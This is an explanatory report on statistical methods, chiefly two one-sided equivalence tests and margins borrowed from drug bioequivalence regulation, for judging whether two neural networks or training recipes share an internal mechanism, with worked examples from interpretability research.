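# Statistical Support for Claims That Two Models Share a Mechanism

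## What it means to say that two models share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Because a network learns its behavior from data, the people who built it usually cannot say how it reaches a particular answer. Researchers look for the explanation in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). After explaining one model, they often claim that the explanation also holds for another, saying that the two models use the same circuit, contain the same features, or solve a task by the same method.

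Such claims matter partly because they save work. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if a small model and a large one work alike on some task, analyzing the small one can replace analyzing the large one, which takes far more work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note more broadly in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that findings and methods will transfer readily between models if the models converge on the same internal representations, and may stay tied to one model family if they do not.

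It is harder to show that two models share a mechanism than to show that they differ. Researchers examine a few models on a limited set of inputs, and the standard statistical tests are designed to detect differences. When such a test finds no difference, the models may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference.

### Basic terms

A model's *behavior* is what it outputs for given inputs, and its *mechanism* is the internal causal process that turns the input into the output. In indirect-object identification, a much-studied example of a behavior, a language model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A model could do this by finding the name that occurs only once or by copying the first name in the sentence. Both procedures give "Mary" here, but if the sentence began "When John and Mary", the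 first would still give "Mary" and the second would give "John".

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that researchers hold responsible for a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, are enough to carry the answer in indirect-object identification. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs recorded on a second prompt, the model preferred the second prompt's answer in more than 90% of cases.

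A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that is said to represent one property of the input, such as whether a request calls for refusal. After He and colleagues removed one such direction from five chat models, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, down from between 65% and 91%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things researchers call features, so the shared features reported in two papers may be different kinds of object.

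A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *run* is one model trained from one seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT in 25 runs that differed only in the initial weights and the shuffling of the training data.

A claim that two models share a mechanism also needs to specify a level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. Barez and colleagues call convergence on algorithms weak universality and convergence on internal representations strong universality, and they judge that there is less evidence for the strong form. Two models can therefore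 share a mechanism at one level and differ at another, so a claim that does not name its level cannot be tested.

### Two models, two recipes or a whole class

"These models share a mechanism" can refer to two particular trained models, to two ways of training models, or to every model of some kind. Papers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph. Each claim needs different evidence because it refers to a different population.

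Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether two trained models handle indirect objects in the same way. The models are fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the prompts, because the laboratory can test only some of them. The population is all prompts of the relevant kind, and each prompt is one replication. A few thousand prompts may be enough to answer the question, and further training runs are irrelevant to it.

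A recipe is the architecture, the data, the optimizer and every other training setting except the seed. A claim about recipes covers models that nobody has trained yet. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the "artifact", a particular trained model, from the "procedure" that produced it. For a claim about recipes, the population is all the models each recipe could produce, and the unit of replication is the training run. Testing one run of each recipe on ten thousand prompts still gives one observation per recipe.

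In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied whether two teams that use the same architecture and the same data end up with the same attention heads. They trained 50 runs of each of their smaller designs and five of GPT-2 small. For every head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. With only one pair of runs, they could not have told whether that dip was typical of the training setup or specific to those two seeds.

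The broadest claims concern a whole class of models. For example, *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that circuits such as induction heads (pairs of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) recur consistently across models and scales. For a claim like this, the population consists of training recipes, and the unit of replication is a recipe developed independently of the others. Fifty models trained with one recipe from different seeds therefore count as one replicate, and models of several sizes from one developer, trained on the same data with the same code, count as little more than one.

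Results from Sun and Toneva show that similarity within one model family may not extend to another. Their congruity score is near 1 when a comparison of internal representations cannot distinguish two models and near 0 when it always can. They compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification. The Pythia models share their training data and differ mainly in size. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Testing only Pythia models, however many, would not have revealed the difference between the families.

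### What a significance test reports

A hypothetical experiment helps explain four statistical terms used in the rest of this report. Suppose a team does five training runs with recipe A and five with recipe B. In each run, the team disables a certain set of heads and measures how far accuracy falls. The average fall differs by 4 percentage points between the recipes, and the standard deviation among runs of the same recipe is about 4.5 points.

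The *null hypothesis* is the statement being tested, here that the recipes have the same average fall. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null as the one observed, if the null and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. In this experiment it is about 0.20. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against the most common misreading, that 0.20 is the probability that the null is true. The p-value cannot be that probability, because its calculation assumes the null is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

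A 95% *confidence interval* contains every difference that a test at the 5% threshold would not reject. Here it runs from about −2.6 to 10.6 points. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true difference. *Power* is the probability, before the data are seen, that the test will reject the null when a stated alternative is true. If the recipes really differed by 5 points, this design would produce a significant result about one time in three.

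The team's observed difference of 4 points is not significant. The result is as compatible with a difference of 8 points as with no difference, because both are 4 points from the observed value.

### Three null hypotheses

Papers on shared mechanisms test three different nulls, and the word "significant" means something different under each.

| Null hypothesis | If the test rejects it | If the test does not reject it |
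|---|---|---|
| No difference between the models | They differ | Nothing follows |
| No relationship between the models | They resemble each other more than chance would produce | Nothing follows |
| A difference of at least δ | They are the same to within δ | Nothing follows |

The classic warning about the null hypothesis of no difference comes from medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in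 cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

In the same note, Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five trials had statistically significant results, but the pooled data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. They blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized the treatment's value.

Researchers still interpret non-significant results as evidence of no effect, despite thirty years of warnings. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimated that between 76% and 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding took it to mean that there was no effect. A similar error occurs in machine learning when researchers claim that a new training method performs "on par" with an old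 one. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, observe that this claim often rests on a non-significant difference between two or three runs per method.

Inferring no difference from a non-significant result not only relies on weak evidence but also creates a bad incentive. An investigator who hopes to find no difference can improve the odds by training fewer runs or using a noisier measure. High power does not make the inference valid. Suppose an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and the observed difference is 2.6 points. The p-value is about 0.09, so the result is not significant, yet 2.6 is closer to 5 than to zero. Greenland and colleagues note that a non-significant result from a test with 90% power can still favor the alternative over the null.

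**No relationship.** Under this null hypothesis, the models have nothing in common beyond what chance would produce, and the researcher hopes to reject it. This is a better design because noise now makes the claim harder to support, but rejecting the null supports only a modest claim. Suppose two fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small each have a 20-head circuit for some task, and the circuits share eight heads. Two sets of 20 heads picked at random from 144 would share fewer than three on average, and would share eight or more about once in 650 tries. The overlap is highly significant, yet 12 of the 20 heads in each circuit are missing from the other.

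Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts various kinds of next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech. They were comparing two tasks within one model, but the same logic applies to two models. For several kinds of punctuation, the resemblance was statistically significant but small, less than 0.3 standard deviations. They reported both the significance and the effect size, as anyone testing the null hypothesis of "no relationship" should. Models trained on similar text to do similar things almost always have something in common, so a test with enough data will almost certainly reject that null.

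**A difference of at least δ.** For this null the researcher names in advance the smallest difference that would count against sameness, the margin δ, and tests the hypothesis that the true difference Δ is at least that large in one direction or the other:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H₁: |Δ| < δ.

Rejecting H₀ supports the statement that the models differ by less than δ. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), does this by ruling out a difference of δ or more in each direction separately. The burden of proof is now on the claim of sameness, as it should be, because a small or noisy experiment fails to reject H₀ and so doesn't support that claim. In the invented experiment on the two recipes, the team could not claim anything with a margin of 5 points, because the data cannot rule out differences well above 5.

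Knopov and Shvai report two training methods that scored within 0.006 of each other on a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test returned a p-value of 0.33. The data did not support a claim that the methods performed equally well or a claim that they differed.

A result can also be significant on both tests. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give an example with heart rates, where the difference in a large sample is significantly different from zero but also significantly smaller than three beats per minute, the limit they had set for a negligible difference. The two results don't contradict each other, because groups can differ by an amount too small to matter.

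A margin applies only to the quantity measured. If disabling certain heads lowers the accuracy of two recipes by the same amount, within δ, the recipes are equivalent in that respect. Whether they share a mechanism depends on how much of the mechanism that measurement captures.

### Why exact identity is out of reach

A margin is needed because no finite sample can show that the difference is exactly zero. However much data a team collects, the confidence interval has some width, so an interval that contains zero also contains nearby values. Altman and Bland wrote that "we can never prove the absence of a relation", and Tomek and colleagues make the same point about showing that a difference is exactly zero.

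He and colleagues supply the mathematics for claims about mechanisms. They define an information distance, D*, as the amount of information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is positive, any procedure that is sure to establish the claim, with an error probability of at most α, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. If D* is zero, no such procedure can assert the claim with probability greater than α, at any sample size, even when the claim is true.

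For example, if an intervention on a set of heads succeeds 90% of the time, establishing that the true rate is below 91% at α = 0.05 takes at least about 5,000 trials on average. This minimum rises to about 540,000 trials for 90.1% and about 54 million for 90.01%, so each further decimal place requires about a hundred times as many trials. The claim that the rate is exactly 90% has alternatives arbitrarily close to it, so its D* is zero and no finite number of trials can establish it.

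There are narrow exceptions. Anyone can verify that two model files are identical by comparing them number by number. A team can also test every input on a finite list instead of sampling. He and colleagues did this for 2,048 pairs of prompts, computing the success rate of every subset of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small. Those rates are exact for that list of prompts but are estimates for any other. Claims about recipes can't be checked exhaustively in practice, because there are far more seeds than anyone could train.

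## Testing for equivalence with two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from drug regulation. Before a company can sell a generic drug, it must show that the generic delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream, on average, as the original. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, argued for showing this with two one-sided tests, the procedure now known as TOST. He argued against the power approach, which drug researchers had mostly used until then.

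The procedure also applies to training recipes, with runs in place of volunteers. The standard error needs a different formula because each volunteer in Schuirmann's studies takes both drugs, while each training run uses only one recipe.

### The two t statistics

Let Δ be recipe A's true average score minus recipe B's. The equivalence null, |Δ| ≥ δ, covers two separate stretches of the number line, Δ ≤ −δ and Δ ≥ δ, and an ordinary t-test cannot handle both at once. TOST splits the problem into two ordinary one-sided tests:

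H₀₁: Δ ≤ −δ, against H₁₁: Δ > −δ

H₀₂: Δ ≥ δ, against H₁₂: Δ < δ

If the data reject both H₀₁ and H₀₂, then Δ is above −δ and below δ, which is the claim of equivalence.

Let d be the observed difference between the averages and SE its standard error, an estimate of how much d would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. With n runs per recipe and sample variances s_A² and s_B²,

SE = √((s_A² + s_B²) / n).

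A t statistic is the distance between an estimate and the null value, divided by the standard error. Here the null values are −δ and δ, so the two statistics are

t_L = (d + δ) / SE and t_U = (δ − d) / SE.

The two test statistics measure how far d lies inside the lower and upper limits, in standard errors. Each test rejects its null if its statistic reaches a critical value t\*, which a t-distributed variable exceeds with probability α. The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the standard error. Two groups of n runs each give 2n − 2 degrees of freedom if the recipes have about the same variance.

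Because both tests must succeed, the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two. In marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a chapter of the manual for a statistics package, a regression predicts a car's fuel economy at 19.7 miles per gallon, with a standard error of 1. The procedure tests whether the true value lies between 17 and 18. The p-value against "17 or less" is 0.004 and the p-value against "18 or more" is 0.95, so the equivalence p-value is 0.95, despite the strong evidence that the true value is above 17.

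The limits need not be equally far from zero. Drug data often have a long tail of high values, and in that case analysts work with logarithms. A tolerance of 20% either way then becomes a range from log 0.8 to log 1.2, which extends further below zero than above it. Each limit goes into its own t statistic, and the rest of the test stays the same.

### The confidence-interval form

A little algebra turns the two tests into a single check on a confidence interval. The first test rejects when (d + δ) / SE ≥ t\*, which rearranges to

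d − t\*·SE ≥ −δ.

The second rejects when (δ − d) / SE ≥ t\*, which rearranges to

d + t\*·SE ≤ δ.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a confidence interval centered on d. TOST therefore supports equivalence exactly when the whole interval lies within the margin.

The interval's confidence level is 1 − 2α, because t\* leaves a probability of α in each tail, so a TOST at the 5% level uses a 90% interval. The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, though readers used to 95% intervals sometimes mistake the 90% interval for a lower standard. A team that required the 95% interval to fit inside the margin would be running TOST at the 2.5% level.

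The interval is also more useful to publish, because a reader who thinks the margin was too generous can compare the interval with a stricter margin.

### Why two tests need no correction

TOST runs two tests, each at the full level α, and keeps its overall error rate at α or below. It therefore doesn't need the stricter levels that researchers usually set when they run several tests, where every extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

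If the recipes are not equivalent, Δ is either at least δ or at most −δ. Suppose it is at least δ, so H₀₂ is true. To claim equivalence wrongly, the team must reject H₀₂, and a test at level α rejects a true null with probability at most α. The team must also reject H₀₁, which cannot make the mistake more likely. The same reasoning applies if Δ is at most −δ.

Statisticians call this the intersection-union method, because the null hypothesis is a union of regions and is rejected only in the intersection of the component tests' rejection regions. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast it with the union-intersection method, whose component tests need levels below α. A typical case is a team that compares two models on two tasks and announces a difference if either task shows one. If the models do not differ on either task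 and the tests are independent, testing each at 5% gives a false positive 9.75% of the time. Lowering the level of each test is necessary when any one success is enough for the claim, but not when the claim needs every test to succeed.

### An example with ten training runs

Suppose a team has found a circuit and scores how well it accounts for a model's behavior, with 1 meaning that the circuit alone reproduces the behavior fully. The team trains five runs with each recipe and sets a margin of 0.05. The scores, which are invented, are:

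- Recipe A: 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88
- Recipe B: 0.89, 0.92, 0.86, 0.90, 0.88

The table gives the analysis for the first three seeds of each recipe and then for all five.

| | First three seeds | All five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, A and B | 0.907 and 0.890 | 0.900 and 0.890 |
| Observed difference d | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Standard error | 0.0226 | 0.0138 |
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 8 |
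| p-value for "no difference" | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| t_L and t_U | 2.95 and 1.47 | 4.35 and 2.90 |
| Critical value t\* at 5% | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.032 to 0.065 | −0.016 to 0.036 |
| TOST p-value | 0.107 | 0.010 |

Across all five seeds, the sample variances are 0.00045 under A and 0.00050 under B. The standard error is √(0.00095 / 5), or 0.0138. The test statistics are 0.060 / 0.0138 = 4.35 and 0.040 / 0.0138 = 2.90, and both exceed 1.86.

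The ordinary test of no difference gives a p-value of about one half with both three and five seeds, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, but TOST can. Three seeds do not support equivalence because the interval extends to 0.065, beyond the margin of 0.05. The observed difference of 0.017 is well inside the margin, but the interval reaches 0.048 on either side of it, so the averages would have had to agree to within 0.002 for three seeds to support equivalence.

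With all five seeds, the interval lies within the 0.05 margin, so the team can claim that the recipes' average scores differ by less than 0.05. It could not claim that they differ by less than 0.03, because the upper end of the interval is 0.036 and the p-value rises to 0.092 at that margin. The data would support any margin above 0.036, so the team has to choose the margin before seeing the interval. Otherwise, it could always find one that passed.

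The team also has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it tests after three seeds, fails to show equivalence, and tests again after five, it has two chances to claim equivalence wrongly, so its error rate can exceed 5%.

These figures also assume that the runs are independent and the scores roughly normally distributed, and five runs are too few to check normality. Scores may also vary more from run to run under one recipe than under the other. Welch's t-test allows for this by adjusting the degrees of freedom, here only from 8 to 7.98.

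### Non-inferiority as the one-sided case

Sometimes only one direction matters. A team may want to show that a circuit accounts for behavior under a new recipe about as well as it did under the old one, and would be pleased if it did better. It then needs only one of the two tests. This is a *non-inferiority* test, and with A as the new recipe its hypotheses are

H₀: Δ ≤ −δ, against H₁: Δ > −δ.

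The team rejects the null if t_L reaches t\* or, equivalently, if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −δ, regardless of the upper end.

The first three seeds in the example pass this test. The lower end of their interval is −0.032 and the p-value is 0.021, so they support the claim that A scores no more than 0.05 below B. They do not support the reverse claim, that B scores no more than 0.05 below A (p = 0.107). TOST is a non-inferiority test in each direction, and marginaleffects reports the two tests separately, as "non-inferiority" and "non-superiority", beside the equivalence p-value.

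A claim that two recipes share a mechanism normally fails if the difference between their circuit scores is large in either direction, so it needs both one-sided tests. A non-inferiority result alone is not evidence of sameness. If the circuit scored 0.99 under A and 0.60 under B, A would easily be non-inferior, even though the circuit would describe A much better than B.

### The power approach

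Schuirmann opposed a method that many researchers would still find natural. The researcher first runs the ordinary test of no difference at the 5% level and does not claim equivalence if the result is significant. If it is not significant, the researcher estimates the power that the test would have had if the true difference had been as large as the margin δ, and may claim equivalence if that power is at least 80%. The reasoning is that the test would probably have detected a difference as large as δ, so a nonsignificant result is evidence that the true difference is smaller.

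The power approach is better than relying on a non-significant result alone, since a very small or noisy experiment will fail the power requirement. But it handles precision the wrong way, because the same observed difference can count as equivalence in a noisy experiment and not in a more precise one. Schuirmann gives an example with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, in which the power requirement allows any standard error up to 6.44. If the observed difference is 10 and the standard error is 6, the difference is 1.67 standard errors from zero. This is not significant, so the result counts as equivalence. If a better experiment finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is 5 standard errors from zero. This is highly significant, so the result does not count as equivalence.

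TOST gives the opposite answer in both cases. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 20.9, which extends just outside the margin. With a standard error of 2, it runs from 6.4 to 13.6, well inside the margin. The more precise experiment shows a real difference, but it is too small to count against equivalence.

Users of the power approach also do not choose how often they wrongly accept equivalence when the true difference is exactly δ. Some assumed that this happens 5% of the time, because they tested at the 5% level, and others assumed 20%, because they required 80% power. Schuirmann showed that the true rate depends on how noisy the experiment is. It peaks at 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100, and the peak approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase.

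The error rate approaches its limit of 0.20 in a very large experiment whose true noise is just low enough to give 80% power. The estimated noise is then almost exactly the true noise, so the experiment nearly always meets the requirement, and the test misses a difference of δ 20% of the time. In a small experiment, the noise estimate is unreliable and often too high, which blocks the claim and keeps the error rate lower.

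The power approach's error rate is close to zero in precise experiments, which is no advantage because it then also rejects recipes that really are equivalent. Schuirmann considers a study with 40 degrees of freedom and a standard error one-eighth of the margin. The power approach accepts equivalence 95% of the time if the true difference is zero, but almost never if it is 60% of the margin, which would be 0.03 for recipes with a margin of 0.05. In the same case, TOST would accept equivalence more than 90% of the time.

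TOST also does better than the power approach in noisy experiments, though neither does well. When the standard error is half the margin and the true difference is zero, TOST accepts equivalence a little less than a quarter of the time, and the power approach almost never does.

In a middle range of noise, the power approach accepts equivalence more often than TOST does for true differences near the edge of the margin. Schuirmann traces this to the power approach's higher error rate. At the noise level where that rate reaches 0.096, he ran TOST at a level of 0.095 instead of 0.05, and it did at least as well as the power approach at every true difference within the margin. A researcher willing to tolerate that error rate can run TOST with a higher α.

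### The objection that TOST is biased

TOST cannot show equivalence when the data are too noisy. The 90% interval extends t\*·SE on each side of the estimate, so if t\*·SE is larger than δ, the interval cannot fit inside the margin wherever it is centered. In the example, the interval from three seeds extended 0.048 on each side. With a margin of 0.03, the test would have failed to show equivalence even if the two averages had been identical.

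A test is *unbiased* if it is at least as likely to reject the null when the null is false as when it is true. *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) showed that TOST is biased. Its chance of supporting equivalence falls to zero as the noise grows, even if the true difference is zero, while a test at the 5% level may falsely support equivalence up to 5% of the time.

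They also constructed an unbiased test. When the noise is high, TOST wrongly claims equivalence far less than 5% of the time, while the new test's error rate stays at 5%. The new test supports equivalence whenever TOST does, and also for some results with large standard errors, so its power is never lower than that of TOST.

Brown and colleagues report that the unbiased test's gain in power over TOST is negligible once the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin, or once the highest attainable power is above 80%, as is often the case in well-designed studies. The gain can be larger when the standard error is larger. With 19 degrees of freedom, a true standard error of 0.55 times the margin and no true difference, the unbiased test has almost twice the power of TOST, but it still establishes equivalence only about one time in four, compared with about one time in seven for TOST.

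The extra power also comes from results that most scientists would not accept as evidence. *The Emperor's New Tests* (Perlman and Wu, 1999) describes an experiment with a margin of 1, an observed difference of zero and a standard error of 100,000. These data could not distinguish a true difference of 1 from one of −1 or 1,000, yet the unbiased test declares equivalence. It has to do so in some such cases, because an unbiased test at the 5% level must declare equivalence at least 5% of the time when equivalence is true, however imprecise the data are. When the data are this imprecise, it can do that only by declaring equivalence more or less at random.

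Schuirmann had made a similar complaint about an earlier rival to TOST, proposed by Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson. Their test's p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. If these are 0.44 and 0.40, neither limit has been ruled out, yet the combined p-value is 0.04 and the result counts as significant. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," Schuirmann wrote, and such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

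Brown and colleagues knew of this criticism but were not persuaded. They looked in likelihood theory and Bayesian theory for a basic principle that would forbid a test from accepting equivalence at arbitrarily high noise, and found none. They point out that any test restricted in this way must lose all its power as the noise increases. For readers who still disliked the idea, they offered two trimmed versions of their test. One sets a ceiling on the noise. The other excludes results where the observed difference is outside the margin, because it would be embarrassing to declare two drugs equivalent while estimating that they are not.

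The two sides of this dispute disagree about what a test is for. If a test is a rule for making decisions, it should be judged by its error rates over many uses, and the unbiased test is better. Perlman and Wu quote two of its defenders, Roger Berger and Jason Hsu, who held that "notions of size, power, and unbiasedness are more fundamental than 'intuition'". Perlman and Wu instead see a test as a way to judge what one set of data shows. On that view, a test that counts pure noise as support for equivalence is defective, whatever its long-run properties. Their view fits claims about shared mechanisms better, because someone who reads that two recipes use the same circuit wants to know whether these particular runs support the claim.

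Practitioners still use TOST. The alternatives add almost nothing in good studies, and they lead to claims the data don't support when a study is poor. Perlman and Wu recommend collecting more observations when power is low, which for a claim about recipes means more training runs.

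## Choosing the margin: what drug regulators do and what carries over

TOST can show that a difference is smaller than δ, but δ has to come from outside the test. Drug regulators have used a standard margin for more than thirty years, with special rules for drugs for which it is unsuitable. Much of their reasoning applies to neural networks, but the specific margins do not.

The current US rules are in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced the agency's 2001 guidance. In its notice of publication, FDA (2026) described the changes from a 2022 draft as clarifications and additional detail, some of it moved from other FDA documents.

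### How a generic drug passes

US law treats a generic as bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Taken literally, that wording could lead readers to mistake a non-significant result for proof of sameness. In practice, FDA asks companies to show, with TOST, that any difference is small.

The companion guidance for generics, FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), describes the usual experiment. Healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, in random order. In this *crossover design* each volunteer is their own control, so lasting differences between people cancel out. A drug's half-life is the time its concentration takes to fall by half. The two doses are more than five half-lives apart, so almost none of the first is left when the volunteer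 takes the second.

After each dose, researchers draw 12 to 18 blood samples and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under that curve, or *AUC*, measures total exposure. Researchers use the highest concentration, *Cmax*, to measure how fast the body absorbs the drug.

Analysts then take logarithms, because the quantities behind AUC multiply:

AUC = F × D / CL,

where F is the fraction of the drug absorbed, D the dose, and CL the person's clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug. In logarithms this becomes a sum, ln F + ln D − ln CL. If one person takes the same dose of both products and clears them equally fast, subtracting one log AUC from the other leaves only the log of the ratio of the fractions absorbed. Averaging logs and converting back gives a *geometric mean*, so the study estimates the ratio of the two products' geometric means. The generic passes if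 the 90% confidence interval for that ratio lies between 80% and 125%.

A history of the field by BEBAC, a consultancy on bioequivalence studies, includes data from 12 volunteers. On the log scale, the new product's average is 0.031 above the original's, a ratio of 103.1%. The standard error is 0.091 with 10 degrees of freedom, so the 90% interval runs from −0.135 to 0.197, or 87.4% to 121.7% as a ratio. This is within the 80–125% limits, so the product passes. Because the interval extends 0.166 on each side, the estimated ratio had to fall between about 94% and 106% to pass. A product with an estimated ratio near 125% would almost certainly fail, so the limits do not allow a generic to deliver 25% too much of the drug, as people sometimes think.

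### Where 80–125% comes from

In the early 1970s, FDA asked only that a generic's average AUC be within 20% of the original's. The power approach that Schuirmann criticized used the same 20% margin, and the 12-volunteer study would have failed it because its estimated power was 46%. The study would also have failed another early rule, which required a 95% interval, calculated without logarithms, to lie within 80–120%.

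By 1992, FDA was recommending logarithms, TOST and an upper limit of 125%. The new limit is the reciprocal of the lower one, so the two are equally far from zero on the log scale:

ln 0.80 = −0.223 and ln 1.25 = +0.223.

The result is therefore the same whichever product is the numerator. With limits of 80–120%, it can depend on that choice. A generic with 122% of the original's exposure would fall outside the limits, but the original would have 82% of the generic's exposure, which is within them.

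The 80% itself came from judgment rather than calculation. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the draft of the current rules, attributes the limits to "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should not reach the market. The agency applies that same judgment to a broad range of drugs.

The limits also protect patients only as far as the measurements reflect what matters to them. BEBAC objects that Cmax is insensitive to even substantial changes in the speed of absorption, because it also depends on the fraction absorbed and on how the body distributes and eliminates the drug. Two products could therefore agree closely on Cmax and still be absorbed at different speeds. Similarly, two models could agree closely on a score meant to represent a mechanism and still differ in the mechanism itself.

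### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

The 80–125% rule compares only averages. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) called this *average bioequivalence* and introduced two alternatives that also account for variability.

*Population bioequivalence* compares two distances. One is between a person who takes the generic (T, for test) and another who takes the original (R, for reference). The other is between two people who both take the original. If μ is a product's mean log exposure and σ² its total variance, the expected squared distances are

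(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² + σ_R² and 2σ_R².

FDA rearranged their ratio into a criterion that equals zero for identical products and must stay below a fixed limit:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²] / σ_R².

A generic can fail this test because its average differs too much from the original's or because it is more variable than the original. For originals with low variability, the FDA replaced the denominator with a constant, because dividing by a very small number would make even a trivial difference look large.

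*Individual bioequivalence* makes the same comparison within one person, the comparison that matters to a patient who switches products. Its criterion adds a term, σ_D², for how much the difference between the products varies from person to person. FDA calculated that if σ_D were 0.136, about 10% of people would have a personal ratio outside 80–125% even if the two products had identical averages.

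Average bioequivalence remains the standard for studies in people. FDA stated in its 2022 draft guidance that regulators no longer use the individual approach and use the population approach mainly for certain laboratory tests of products such as metered sprays. *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the final guidance still covers both average and population bioequivalence.

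### Limits that depend on variability

Some drugs produce very different blood levels when the same person takes the same product twice, so studies of them need more volunteers. In its 2001 guidance, FDA estimated the number a simple crossover needs for 80% power if the products truly differ by 5%. The estimate rises from 12 volunteers when the within-person standard deviation is 0.15 on the log scale to 108 when it is 0.50.

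FDA therefore allows wider limits for *highly variable* drugs, whose within-person variability is at least 30%. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.294 on the log scale. Volunteers take the original at least twice, so that researchers can measure its within-person standard deviation, σ_WR. In the 2022 draft, the limits on the log scale are

±(ln 1.25 / 0.25) × σ_WR, or about ±0.893 × σ_WR.

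If σ_WR is 0.40, this gives ±0.357, which converts to limits of about 70% and 143%. FDA calls the method *reference scaling*. Because the study only estimates σ_WR, the test uses a confidence bound that allows for error in both the difference and the standard deviation. The estimated ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%, so a drug with an estimate of 130% fails even though that is inside the widened limits.

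The limits jump at the switch between the two rules, from 80–125% just below 0.294 to about 77–130% at 0.294, so a tiny change in the estimated variability can change the verdict.

For *narrow-therapeutic-index* drugs, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm, the generic must pass both a reference-scaled test and the ordinary 80–125% test, so scaling can tighten the limits but not loosen them. FDA also requires that the ratio of the two products' within-person standard deviations, generic over original, have a 90% confidence interval whose upper end is at most 2.5.

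### Justifying a margin for a mechanism score

To compare two particular trained models, a team can use a close counterpart of the crossover design, running both models on the same prompts so that each prompt acts as its own control. For claims about either two models or two recipes, the team can base its margin on consequences, variation between seeds, or convention.

A margin based on consequences comes closest to FDA's clinical judgment. Suppose a laboratory finds that disabling a set of heads in models from recipe A suppresses an unwanted behavior on 97% of prompts, and it wants to disable the same heads in models from recipe B. If a 5-point difference in the success rate would force it to repeat the analysis, 5 points is a defensible margin for that use. A monitoring system that must catch rare failures might need a margin of 1 point, just as drugs with a narrow therapeutic index need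 tighter limits.

If nobody has measured what happens when a circuit score falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the team cannot base the margin on practical consequences. It can at least set an upper limit by scoring models that are known to differ. For instance, Sun and Toneva's average congruity score was 0.60 lower between the GPT-2 and Pythia families than within the GPT-2 family, so a margin near 0.60 on that score would be too wide to distinguish the two families.

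A team can adapt reference scaling to models by basing the margin on seed variation. The team trains several runs with the reference recipe, calculates the standard deviation of their scores, and sets the margin at some multiple of it. The test then shows whether changing the recipe has a large effect compared with changing the seed. Because two seeds produce two different models, the closest precedent is population bioequivalence, which compares different people.

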